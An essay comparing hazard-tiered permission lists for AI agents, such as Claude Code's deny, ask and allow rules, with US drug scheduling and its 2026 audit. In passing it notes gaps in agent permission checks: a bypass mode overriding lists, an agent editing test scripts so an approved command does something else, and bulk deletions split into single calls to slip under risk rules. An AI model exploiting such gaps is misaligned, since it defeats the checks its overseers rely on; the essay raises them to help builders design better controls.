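# Hazard-tiered permission lists for AI agents, and what drug scheduling shows about them

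## What a tiered permission list is, and how drug schedules work

A hazard-tiered permission list is a set of rules about what an AI agent may do. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that pursues a task by taking actions through other software. Whoever writes the list sorts the agent's possible actions into tiers by hazard, which means how bad the harm from an action could be and how likely it is. More hazardous tiers get stricter controls. For example, a company might let an agent search its mail archive freely, require a person's approval before the agent writes to a customer, and bar it from deleting mailboxes.

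United States drug law has used tiers of this kind since 1970. Regulators have spent more than fifty years assigning drugs to tiers, moving them, and finding out which ones they had misplaced or lost control of, while agent builders have only a few years' experience with permission lists. Drugs differ from software commands in many ways, so each part of the comparison needs testing before anyone draws a lesson from it.

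### How a call passes through a permission check

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for engineering teams, defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An agent consists of a model that makes the decisions, instructions that set out how the agent should behave, and tools, which are functions for interacting with other systems. A tool might search a database, send an email or update a customer's record. A simple chatbot is not an agent by this definition because its model does not control a sequence of steps towards a goal. An agent works in a loop: the model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches another stopping point, such as an error or a limit on the number of turns.

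A call is one use of a tool with particular arguments, which are the details that fill in the request. Emailing one colleague and emailing ten thousand customers are both calls to the email tool. The model only writes the request, and the software carries it out. A permission check runs between those two steps.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a check of this kind. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a bug and confirm that the fix works. The model generates a call to Bash, a tool that runs typed commands, with the argument `npm test`, which starts the project's tests. Before the call runs, the software checks it against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. A deny match blocks the call, an ask match makes the software pause for confirmation, and an allow match lets the call run without a pause. The software applies the first match it finds, so a narrow allow rule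 cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

In this example, no rule mentions `npm test`, and the command is not one of the built-in read-only commands, such as listing a directory, that Claude Code runs without asking. In manual mode, Claude Code therefore stops and shows the programmer the command with a short description. This kind of stop is called an approval gate. The programmer can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again. If they choose the last option, Claude Code saves a new allow rule and runs later `npm test` commands without asking. A no without a comment ends the agent's turn. If the programmer adds a comment to the refusal, the model receives it as the reason and continues working.

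Users can also settle the outcome in advance. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a small configuration that lets the same agent run `git status`, which reports the state of a project's files, without asking, but requires it to ask before running `git push`, which sends changes to a shared copy. A more cautious user could block `git push` with a deny rule. Allow, ask and refuse are the simplest set of controls that a tiered list can use. OpenAI recommends a similar approach, in which a team rates each tool as low, medium or high risk and the rating triggers a response, such as a pause for further checks.

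The software applies these rules, not the model. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. If a model misunderstands its task and attempts a forbidden call, the call will fail, provided that the rule matches the command as the model wrote it.

### Allow-lists, deny-lists and the default rule

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an allow-list as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows, and a deny-list, which it calls a blocklist, as the equivalent list of elements that a policy blocks. In practice, the main difference is that a system with an allow-list refuses anything not listed, while one with a deny-list permits it. If an allow-list lets an agent email only three named colleagues, a message to a fourth fails. If a deny-list contains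 only `rm`, the command that deletes files, the agent may run any other command, including one its owner never thought about.

The default rule determines what happens to an item that is on no list, and a builder can often set it separately from the lists. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the developer sets it by choosing a mode. When a call needs approval and no rule mentions it, the software passes it to a function the developer has written, which decides, in the default mode; refuses it in the "don't ask" mode; and approves it, with a few exceptions, in the "bypass permissions" mode. This setting can change the effect of the whole list. For example, if a developer lists only the file-reading tool as allowed and then turns on the bypass mode, the agent can still run commands and edit files.

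Refusing by default is safer, but it makes the list's author responsible for every legitimate action the list leaves out. The definition of such a policy in the US government's NIST glossary therefore includes "a clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions".

### The five schedules

Before 1970, federal drug control in the United States was a patchwork of tax, trade and criminal laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) traces serious regulation of the domestic trade to the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914. Over the following decades, Congress extended control from narcotics to marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens. In 1970 it replaced nearly all of these laws with a single framework, the Controlled Substances Act. The Act has two competing aims, to give patients access to useful medicines and to protect the public from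 the harm the same substances cause when misused.

The Act sorts controlled substances into five schedules, from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule V, the least strict. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which runs the system, must ordinarily make three findings before it places a substance on a schedule. They concern the substance's potential for abuse, its accepted medical use, and either its safety (for Schedule I) or its risk of dependence (for Schedules II through V). The law waives these findings when a treaty requires control and for immediate precursors, which are chemicals one step away from a controlled drug. The table condenses the findings from section 812 of title 21 of the U.S. Code and takes its examples from the DEA's *Drug Scheduling* page.

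| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety for use under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, in some cases with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe psychological or physical dependence | Oxycodone, fentanyl |
| III | Less than in I and II | Yes | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, testosterone |
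| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Abuse may lead to limited dependence relative to III | Valium, Xanax |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Abuse may lead to limited dependence relative to IV | Lyrica, Robitussin AC (a cough syrup with codeine) |

The examples show drugs' current schedules, which sometimes differ from the ones Congress first chose. The original lists in the U.S. Code put amphetamine and methylphenidate in Schedule III, but the DEA now gives Adderall and Ritalin, which contain those drugs, as examples of Schedule II. Marijuana is probably the best-known drug in Schedule I, but it would make a confusing example. *Disentangling Drug Rescheduling, Decriminalization, and Legalization*, a Texas Law Review essay, describes a recent Justice Department order to reschedule medical marijuana and argues that the order has left federal policy more fractured.

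The statute defines abuse potential for the lower schedules by comparison with higher ones, not by a fixed measure. It compares Schedule III with I and II, Schedule IV with III, and Schedule V with IV. An official therefore ranks a new drug against drugs already on the lists, and an early mistake can distort later placements.

The other feature is that drugs in Schedules I and II both have a high potential for abuse, and the Congressional Research Service points out that medical use separates them. Cocaine is in Schedule II because it has an accepted medical use, and LSD is in Schedule I because it has none. The strictest drug tier therefore depends partly on a judgment about benefit, which a list that sorts agent actions by hazard alone does not include. A builder who copied the drug scheme closely would have to ask whether anyone has a legitimate need for each dangerous action.

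A substance's schedule determines how tightly the law restricts its production, distribution and possession, and what penalties apply. Congress set each schedule's package of controls by statute. In *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, the law professors Lawrence and Pozen (2026) compare this to a preset menu, because officials choose which package a drug gets but cannot change what the package contains. They also argue that the five schedules contain only two models of control. Schedule I is a ban with a narrow exception for research, while Schedules II to V all permit medical use and differ in degree. Drugs on no schedule belong to a third model, the ordinary market.

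### Who decides

The U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2023) gives the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, the power to add a substance to a schedule, move it to another, or remove it. The Attorney General has delegated that power to the department's DEA, which also licenses the companies and professionals who handle controlled drugs and investigates illegal trade in them.

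Before the DEA begins formal rulemaking, it must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation. HHS has passed that work to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also approves medicines for sale. The FDA weighs a list of statutory factors and recommends whether to control the substance and on which schedule. If it recommends against control, the DEA may not schedule the drug, according to the Congressional Research Service.

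Sources disagree on how far the rest of the FDA's advice binds the DEA. The Congressional Research Service calls the scientific and medical findings binding. Justice Department lawyers, whose opinion Lawrence and Pozen cite, concluded in 2024 that the findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking starts, and after that deserve "significant deference". *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that scholars still dispute the division of power. Congress can also bypass both agencies and schedule a drug through ordinary legislation, without making any scientific findings.

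### Two lists in one law

The Act combines two lists with opposite default rules, although people often speak of the schedules as a single list of forbidden drugs. A comparison with agent permissions has to treat the two lists separately.

The first is a deny-list of substances. A drug generally comes under the Controlled Substances Act only if Congress or the DEA has put it, or a class that includes it, on a schedule. The exceptions are chiefly close imitations of drugs in Schedules I and II. Most medicines are unscheduled. The DEA estimated in 2010 that controlled substances accounted for 10 to 11 percent of all US prescriptions. Congress excluded alcohol and tobacco by name. Kratom, a tree whose leaves can act as a stimulant or a sedative, was still unscheduled in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the DEA had named it a "drug of concern". The FDA's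 requirements for medicines still apply to unscheduled drugs, and states may impose their own controls.

Once a substance is scheduled, the default changes from permitted to prohibited. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), a case about home-grown medical marijuana, the U.S. Supreme Court described a "closed regulatory system" in which nobody may make, distribute, dispense or possess a controlled substance except as the Controlled Substances Act authorizes. People and firms mostly get authorization by registering with the DEA, and the register works as an allow-list.

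An oxycodone tablet, for example, goes from a registered manufacturer to a registered distributor and then to a registered pharmacy, which dispenses it to a patient with a prescription from a registered practitioner. Each registration covers specific activities, and a firm needs a separate one for each principal place of business where it makes, distributes or dispenses controlled drugs. A holder cannot transfer a registration without the DEA's written consent. Patients, called "ultimate users" in the Act, can possess drugs they have lawfully obtained for themselves or their household without registering, but a patient who shares the drugs with others may be guilty of illegal distribution. For Schedule I drugs, the second list is almost empty, because the only lawful handling is in federally approved research.

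Lawrence and Pozen describe this second layer as a licensing regime with a criminal backstop, in which people inside the system must follow its conditions and people outside it face prosecution. Drug control differs here from agent permissions, because a permission check can stop an agent's call before it has any effect. The DEA can inspect a pharmacy's records and require a locked cabinet, but the Act provides no way to intercept a sale between two strangers as it happens, so the law has to rely on punishment afterwards.

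A builder could still give an agent system the same two layers. The deny-list would name the hazardous tools, such as one that makes payments, and leave every other tool open to any agent. The allow-list would name the agents that may use the payment tool, perhaps only the one that settles invoices. Claude Code separates the two layers less clearly. Its rules name tools and commands, and who holds a permission depends largely on where the rule is stored. An organization can share one settings file among all its developers, and each developer can add their own rules.

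## Choosing what to classify: a substance or a product, a tool or a single call

Before putting items in tiers, someone has to decide what counts as one item. A regulator could classify codeine wherever it occurs, or only a particular cough syrup that contains it. A builder could classify the email tool, or one email to one recipient. Narrower units let mild and dangerous cases go in different tiers, but they make the list longer and require someone to check more details each time.

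### One molecule in several schedules

US drug law classifies both substances and the products that contain them. The eCFR's *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, the government's online edition of the scheduling rules, lists codeine, an opioid painkiller, in Schedule II on its own. A tablet that combines codeine with a therapeutic amount of another active, non-narcotic ingredient is in Schedule III if it contains no more than 90 milligrams of codeine. For liquids, the Schedule III limit is 1.8 grams per 100 milliliters. A syrup with 200 milligrams per 100 milliliters qualifies for Schedule V if its other ingredients give it real medicinal value. Presumably the weaker mixtures are less attractive to misuse because a person would have to swallow a lot of syrup, including its other ingredients, to get a large dose of codeine.

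A molecule's schedule can depend on features of the product other than its strength. THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, is generally in Schedule I. Syndros, an approved oral solution containing THC, is in Schedule II, and Marinol, an approved capsule of synthetic THC in sesame oil, is in Schedule III. The Justice Department's April 2026 order on marijuana did not change the schedule of either medicine, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

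The unit of classification can even be a single brand. Schedule II covers methamphetamine and its isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. One isomer is the active ingredient in Vicks VapoInhaler, an over-the-counter decongestant. The rules exclude the inhaler from every schedule by listing its company, trade name and drug content.

Product-level entries need upkeep because manufacturers change their products and buyers may try to extract the drug. The DEA can exempt laboratory and industrial preparations from many controls, but one containing a narcotic qualifies only if the narcotic "cannot in practice be removed". A manufacturer that changes the composition or trade name must apply again for the exemption.

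At the other extreme, an entry can cover a whole chemical class, including substances that regulators have not named individually. Schedule III includes derivatives of barbituric acid, the parent compound of a family of sedatives, and a separate entry covers relatives of fentanyl. However, related chemicals can have very different effects. Schedule II covers derivatives of opium as a class, which would otherwise include naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The entry therefore excludes naloxone and ten other compounds by name.

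Many class entries in the drug schedules apply "unless specifically excepted or unless listed in another schedule", so a specific entry overrides a general one. In Claude Code, a general deny rule overrides a specific allow rule, so a builder who wants to exempt one harmless command, as regulators exempted naloxone, has to narrow the deny rule.

### An example office agent

A fixed example makes it easier to compare the units available to an agent builder. Suppose a company's finance and administration office has an agent that can take ten kinds of action:

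| Action | What the agent does | What varies from call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Search files | Finds and opens documents in shared storage | Folder, search terms, number of results |
| Read payroll | Looks up pay and bank details | One employee or the whole staff |
| Read email | Opens messages in the office inbox | Sender, dates, number of messages |
| Draft email | Saves a message without sending it | Recipient, text, attachments |
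| Send external email | Sends a message to someone outside the company | Recipients, text, attachments |
| Share a file | Gives another person access to a document | Who gets access, and whether they can edit |
| Change a meeting | Moves or cancels a calendar event | One event or a series, who gets a notice |
| Pay an invoice | Transfers money to a supplier | Amount, receiving account |
| Delete records | Removes entries from a company database | Which entries, how many, whether a copy remains |
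| Run code | Executes a script or a typed command | The entire program |

### Classifying whole agents and tools

The broadest unit to classify is the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates complete systems on several risk dimensions. In its worked example, a hypothetical agent that calls outside services under human supervision scored an average of 2.08, with 3s for how many systems it could reach and how many paths data could leave by. Those two 3s put it in Tier 3, high risk, and according to the framework, tool-using agents tend to be high risk. A company could use such a rating to decide which agents need a review before launch. A permission check could not use it to block the office agent's payments and allow its file searches, because both come from the same agent.

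Most tiered lists therefore classify tools. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) tests whether a model's internal activity reveals how risky its next action will be. To label risk, Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to sort the tools in an NVIDIA dataset of recorded agent tasks into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk tools. The low tier contains searches and lookups, the medium tier limited changes such as writing a file or creating an image, and the high tier logins, outgoing messages and dangerous commands.

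This method covers nearly a thousand tools with a short list of words, and each tool needs only one label. But names are a weak guide to what tools do. The scheme puts `run-code` in the medium tier and `python_exec` and `shell-exec` in the high tier, although all three names suggest a tool that runs code. `run-code` may have tighter limits than the others, but its name doesn't show that. Tatsat and Shater call the scheme heuristic.

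The labels also transferred poorly. On unseen tasks from the same dataset, the researchers' predictors matched the risk labels for 88 to 96 percent of tool calls. On a different benchmark, agreement fell to between 44 and 53 percent. In one of the same-dataset tests, though, about 89 percent of the calls were low-risk, so a predictor that always answered "low" would have scored almost as well as the weaker ones. Unfamiliar tasks probably explain some of the drop, but Tatsat and Shater also point to the difficulty of mapping one set of tool categories onto another. A keyword list written for one set of tools may not work for the next.

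A classifier can use more than a tool's name. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the program discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and input format, then labels the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the action has external effects. The program stores these labels and uses them to apply the user's rules to every later call. If a label is uncertain, the program asks the user. But it never examines a call's arguments, so an email tool has the same labels whether it sends a thank-you note or the whole payroll.

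A tool's description may also be hard to trust because it may be only its maker's account, whereas a chemist can test what is in a tablet. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, warns that a tool's risk hints may be untrustworthy and that builders must combine them with their own policy.

### Classifying calls

Younesi's own scheme classifies each call together with its arguments. It belongs to a system in which a small model works on the user's device and passes difficult steps to a larger one. The system demands more confidence before it lets the small model carry out a risky step. The scheme has four tiers:

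| Tier | Description | Example calls |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Read-only | Search the calendar within a date range |
| R1 | Reversible change with little impact | Save a draft email; rename a file in the user's own workspace |
| R2 | Change that is visible externally or affects money or privacy | Email an outside recipient; share a file with an outsider |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file; delete a recurring event |

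Tatsat and Shater's scheme treats every call to `sendemail` as high-risk because the tool is high-risk. In Younesi's scheme, a single tool can be R0 for a narrow read and R2 or R3 when its arguments widen the possible damage. Looking up one employee's pay and exporting the entire payroll could fall in different tiers, even if the office agent uses one tool for both. But the tier descriptions don't fully support this. R1 and R2 both describe changes, and a bulk export changes nothing, so someone who followed the wording strictly might leave it in R0.

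It is also unclear how much the tiers helped. In a test of 52 steps, Younesi compared the full system with a version that ignored risk but passed the same share of steps to the larger model. Both completed the same number of tasks. The full system carried out two wrong actions in R2 or above and the other carried out three, a difference Younesi considers too small to be conclusive. No action in the test was in R3.

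Nobody can list every possible call in advance, so a builder who classifies individual calls has to write rules about their arguments. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes rules for adjusting a call's risk level in business software used by a chain of stores. A call goes up one level if it affects more than ten entities, overwrites published content or has no undo path. It goes down one level if it affects a single entity or stays within the agent's own store. Such rules can treat deleting one record differently from deleting five hundred without separate entries on the list. But if an agent deleted five hundred records one at a time, each call would go down a level for affecting a single entity.

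Another option is to split a tool into narrower tools that can each be rated by name. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) stores a low, medium or high risk rating with each tool, and its example of a high-risk tool is `transaction.hard_delete`. If permanent deletion and bulk export are separate tools, the software can apply strict rules to them without interpreting arguments. Drug law similarly gives weak codeine syrup its own entry. The drawback is that the builder has more tools to maintain and the agent has more to choose from.

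### Classifying sequences

The damage comes from the five hundred separate deletions combined, so a check that looks at one call at a time may miss it. A builder can instead classify a sequence of calls, or the set of permissions that makes the sequence possible. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) takes the second approach. In its proposed design, an agent that can read the company database cannot also have permission to send external email or make web requests. If a task seems to need both, the system removes the permission to communicate externally. Drug law comes closest to this when it schedules immediate precursors such as phenylacetone, which is in Schedule II because it is one step away from amphetamine.

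Combination rules can block a lot of legitimate work. Companies often read from an internal database and send the result to another internal system by web request. Noyan acknowledges that his ban would disrupt this unless the rule treated internal addresses differently from public ones, which requires checking the call's arguments.

Sequences of calls are also hard to predict. An agent investigating a software fault may at first need only to read a ticket, then find that it must inspect the code, and later that it must run it. A system that sets permissions from the original request must either interrupt the work to request more or grant too much at the start.

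### Why builders separate reading from writing

Noyan's design has 15 permissions, and it separates reading from writing wherever the security consequences differ. Reading mainly risks exfiltration, where data reaches someone who should not have it. Writing risks impersonation and persistence, where an attacker leaves a lasting change to exploit later. The office agent could leak every salary in the company without altering a record. It could also deceive a supplier by sending an email in the finance director's name, even if the email contained nothing confidential.

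The split is also convenient to enforce, because each of Noyan's permissions corresponds to something the fictional company in his study can issue or withhold separately, such as an access token for its chat system. He rejected a general "internal search" permission because no single credential would grant it. The list has no permission for writing to the database because the company never allows agents to do that.

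Read-only access can still be unsafe. Noyan treats database access as high-risk, along with external email, and reading the company's internal wiki as low-risk. Tatsat and Shater's keyword scheme puts financial data access in its low tier because a lookup changes nothing. For an agent that handles payroll, Noyan's approach is better because the main danger is disclosure.

Some schemes add a third category. *RATION* (2026) has a model label each tool as read, write or execute, where "execute" means starting an interaction with an outside party. Sending an external email would count as execute, and saving a draft as write. The term can mislead because programmers normally use "execute" to mean running code.

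### Command lines and browsers

A command line fits none of these categories, because it can read a file, change it, delete it or send it elsewhere, depending on what the agent types. *MCPWorld* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use computers, lists its command-line tool as an observation tool and describes it as running read-only commands. Tatsat and Shater put `shell-exec` in their highest tier. Both labels make sense for the uses the researchers had in mind, but neither describes everything a command line can do.

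Web browsers raise the same difficulty. A click that opens a news story and a click that confirms a payment may be identical calls except for their position on the screen. To tell them apart, the software has to check what the page displays at that moment.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, labels each tool by whether it lets the agent perceive, reason or act, and by whether it gives access to a narrow environment, such as a single service, or a general one, such as a browser. A builder could use the second label to find tools for which a single tier would mean little.

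Browsers, command lines and Python interpreters are too common to treat as exceptions. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that current frameworks for general-purpose agents work mainly through them. The paper replaces them with many task-specific tools. A builder could label each of these more precisely, but the agent must first find the right one, which in this setup requires a separate search function.

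The alternative is to keep the command line and classify the commands. Claude Code does this when it treats `git status` and `git push` differently. This approach works best when the text of a command shows its effect, which it doesn't always do. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's files specify, so an agent that can edit those files can change what an approved command does. The argument to the office agent's "run code" action is an entire program, so a builder who wants to classify each call has to work out what that program will do before it runs.

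## Assigning each item to a tier

Once the units are settled, someone has to decide how hazardous each one is. US drug regulators gather evidence about a substance and match it to the statutory description of a schedule, without calculating a score. In 2010, a panel of British drug experts instead gave each drug a numerical score. Agent builders can use either method, and both have known weaknesses.

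### From request to rule

According to slides by the FDA's Dominic Chiapperino, the FDA can begin a drug review when a company seeks approval for a new medicine that people might abuse, the DEA can ask for one when a new drug appears on the street, and an outside petitioner can request a change to a drug's status. The law requires HHS to notify the DEA when a company applies to market a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen with apparent potential for abuse, according to an FDA staff manual.

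The FDA's staff then work through eight factors that Congress wrote into the Controlled Substances Act:

1. The drug's potential for abuse, either on its own or compared with other drugs
2. Any scientific evidence of how it acts on the body
3. How much scientists know about the drug more generally
4. How people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
5. How widespread, lasting and serious the abuse is
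6. Any danger to public health
7. How likely it is to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control

Some of these factors are laboratory questions, and others concern what people are currently doing with the drug. The Act does not weight the factors or provide a formula for combining them. They serve as evidence for the three findings that determine a drug's schedule. The FDA also gets input from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal research agency, but under a memorandum between the two, the institute's opinions do not bind the FDA.

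HHS sends the resulting evaluation and recommendation to the DEA. The dispute over how far this advice binds the DEA is about how to read one sentence of the Act. Its first clause makes the recommendations binding, and its second forbids the DEA to control a drug if HHS advises against control. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, the law professor Marks (2025) reads the clauses as two separate powers, so HHS can block control and can also use its scientific and medical findings to limit which schedules the DEA may choose. The Justice Department's lawyers think the second clause limits the first, so that only a recommendation against control binds the DEA through the end of its rulemaking. If HHS recommended Schedule IV for a new sedative and the DEA preferred Schedule III, the department's reading would let the DEA choose Schedule III at the end of its rulemaking, as long as it gave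 proper weight to the HHS view. On Marks's reading, the DEA could not do so by contradicting the medical findings.

The DEA next publishes a proposed rule. Interested parties can ask for a formal hearing, where witnesses answer questions and a judge takes evidence. Hearings can be long. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page for the 2026 marijuana case lists transcripts for eleven days of them. The DEA then makes the final decision and publishes a rule.

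No company would do all this for every tool its agent can use, but it could have someone with technical knowledge write down what a tool can do before the person who wants to use it argues for a tier. Drug regulators have followed that order for decades, and a recent audit examined how well they do it.

### What the auditors found

In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of drug scheduling. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), the review covered 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required the DEA to obtain an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and it did so every time. The DEA had published final decisions on 84 of those 95, and all 84 matched HHS's recommendations. The other 113 substances went through routes that don't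 require an evaluation, such as an order that carries out a drug treaty.

However, the auditors found that the DEA had no procedures telling its staff how to evaluate or schedule a substance, and that the FDA had never defined "potential for abuse", according to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026). The Drug Report opposes moving marijuana to a lower schedule, but it quotes the audit directly on these points. FDA officials told the auditors that they rely on "professional judgment" instead.

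Bureaucracy Times recounts how both agencies defended their practice. The DEA said that the statute is clear and its staff are qualified scientists. The FDA said that evaluations differ too much for a written policy to fit them all, and that its staff learn the eight-factor analysis from one another. But FDA officials acknowledged that the missing definition causes trouble when a substance, such as the veterinary sedative xylazine, doesn't resemble anything on the schedules. A system of relative rankings should struggle most with such a substance, because officials have no similar drug to compare it with.

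The GAO concluded that the gaps could make future decisions less consistent, and the agencies accepted its recommendations. Its audit did not show that any particular drug was in the wrong schedule. But missing documentation can cause problems even when the decision is sound. The audit makes no finding about marijuana, yet opponents of rescheduling asked to put the audit into evidence, and a DEA judge paused the case while he considered it (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). The DEA maintains that the audit does not weaken its proposal (Angell, 2026, *DEA Says Trump's Marijuana Rescheduling Move Isn't Weakened By Federal Watchdog Report*).

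Marks, writing before the audit, argues that the division of labor has collapsed, although the 84 matches out of 84 look like strong evidence that it works. In his account, Congress split the work so that health officials would decide the scientific questions and law enforcement officials the rest, but HHS often adopts the DEA's scientific findings and proposals instead of testing them. He adds that courts have deferred to the DEA's reading of the statute, and he points to MDMA (ecstasy), which the DEA put in Schedule I over the objections of researchers and clinicians.

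The audit's figures cannot settle this argument, because the agencies' conclusions would match whether the DEA follows HHS or HHS tends to approve whatever the DEA proposes. Settling it would require data on how often the agencies disagreed at first and which one gave way. Marijuana is one case where HHS led. It recommended a lower schedule in 2023 after decades of DEA refusals, and the DEA accepted HHS's analysis under pressure from the Justice Department's lawyers.

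A company that has its security and product teams agree on every tier should be equally cautious about what their agreement means. If the teams score each tool separately before comparing results, the company will at least have a record of their disagreements.

### What counts as accepted medical use

HHS reached its new conclusion about marijuana largely by changing the test for "currently accepted medical use", a phrase the Act does not define. The test matters because the DEA has held since the 1970s that any drug without an accepted medical use must go in Schedule I, whatever its potential for abuse, as the law professor Robert Mikos explains in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (2024).

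The DEA's older test has five parts. Scientists must know the drug's chemistry and be able to reproduce it, adequate studies must show that it is safe, well-controlled studies must show that it works, qualified experts must accept it, and the evidence must be widely available. These conditions closely follow the requirements for approving a new medicine. In practice, meeting them requires several randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment. The DEA never found that the research on marijuana met the test.

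Under its two-part test from 2023, HHS considers whether licensed practitioners have widespread experience with medical use of the drug under state programs, and whether some credible scientific evidence supports at least one of those uses. HHS decided that practitioners had enough experience with marijuana because more than 30,000 of them had recommended it to patients in 38 states with medical marijuana laws.

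Critics of the change have found some support in the GAO audit. According to The Drug Report, FDA officials told the auditors that the two-part test is "an additional framework" that has not replaced the other methods, and that FDA approval of a medicine is the most straightforward way to establish an accepted use. The outlet treats this as an admission that the new test was never the standard. The quotations support a narrower conclusion, that the FDA now recognizes more than one way to show medical use. This is still awkward, because the same drug can pass one test and fail another, so its schedule depends on which test is used.

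Mikos argues that both tests keep drugs in Schedule I. The DEA's test requires trials that researchers can hardly run, because Schedule I itself restricts research on the drug. The HHS test removes that obstacle but requires practitioners to have used the drug widely, which they can do only after voters or legislators in many states have authorized it. He doubts that psilocybin, LSD or MDMA will meet that requirement soon.

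An agent builder could create the same trap. If a company will relax the controls on a tool only after the agent has used it safely a thousand times, but those controls block all use, the agent can never meet that condition. The company could avoid this by letting the agent use the tool on test accounts with invented data, an option drug researchers don't have.

### Should one scale combine danger and usefulness?

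Mikos also questions whether medical use should have so much influence. He imagines a drug with less potential for abuse than those in Schedules I and II, no accepted medical use, and only a limited risk of dependence. The abuse finding points to Schedule III, the medical finding to Schedule I, and the dependence finding to Schedule V. The Act does not specify which finding should prevail. The DEA gives priority to the medical finding, reasoning that only Schedule I describes drugs with no accepted medical use.

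Mikos replies that Schedule I also describes drugs with a high potential for abuse, which his imaginary drug lacks. He proposes that the DEA stop placing such drugs in Schedule I merely because they have no accepted medical use. This would help even if the tests for medical use stayed just as strict.

The DEA's position has some practical logic. Schedules II to V control drugs largely through the doctors who prescribe them and the pharmacies that dispense them, so those controls have little effect on a drug with no medical use. But this is a reason to design suitable controls for low-risk drugs without a medical use. These drugs are still less dangerous than heroin, and a person who relies on the schedules to judge danger will be misled.

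The same confusion can arise on an agent's permission list. Suppose the office agent from the earlier example could also rename the shared printer. Nobody needs it to do this, and not much would go wrong if it did. Under the DEA's rule, renaming the printer would go in the strictest tier, along with wiping the company database. An engineer alerted to a blocked action in that tier could not tell from the tier whether the agent had tried something trivial or disastrous. Paying invoices is the reverse case, because it is dangerous but the office needs it every week.

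Usefulness still matters when the builder decides what to permit. Least privilege, a standard principle in computer security, means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. It justifies refusing the printer action, which the builder can do by leaving the action off the agent's allow-list. The hazard tier can then record only how much harm the action could do. Separate entries for hazard and need will serve better than a single label that combines them.

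### Scoring drugs with weights

A hazard scale still has to combine different kinds of harm. Nutt, King and Phillips did this in *Drug harms in the UK* (The Lancet, 2010) using multicriteria decision analysis, a method for comparing options that differ in several ways. A panel of experts scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm in a one-day workshop. Nine were harms to the user, including death, dependence and lost relationships, and the other seven were harms to other people, including injury, crime and economic cost.

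On each criterion, the panel gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 50 meant half as much harm of that kind. The experts then weighted the criteria by comparing how much the difference between no harm and the most harmful drug mattered on each one. A criterion that sounds grave can therefore get a small weight if even the most harmful drug does little harm of that kind. Economic cost got the largest weight, 12.8 percent, followed by injury to others at 11.5 percent and crime at 10.2 percent. Dependence, one of the three statutory findings in US law, got 5.7 percent.

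The total for a drug is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight:

total harm = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 16 × score 16)

Alcohol scored highest, at 72 out of 100, ahead of heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. The scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the three classes in British drug law, which puts ecstasy and LSD in the strictest class and doesn't classify alcohol at all.

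Whether alcohol or crack cocaine ranks higher depends on how much weight harm to users gets relative to harm to others. Alcohol got 46 of its 72 points from harm to other people, while crack cocaine got 37 of its 54 from harm to the user. The panel gave harm to users 46 percent of the total weight, and Nutt and colleagues calculated that this share would have to rise to nearly 70 percent before crack cocaine overtook alcohol. They took this as a sign that the ranking was stable, and a small disagreement about weights would indeed not move alcohol from first place. But the calculation does not show that someone who cared mainly about the user would be wrong to put crack cocaine first.

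Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) criticized the exercise in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They argued that one number cannot capture such different harms, and that a ranking of harms under present laws doesn't show what would happen under different ones. Alcohol does so much damage partly because it is legal and widely used. An effectively banned drug might do little harm and get a low score, but that would be a poor reason to lift the ban.

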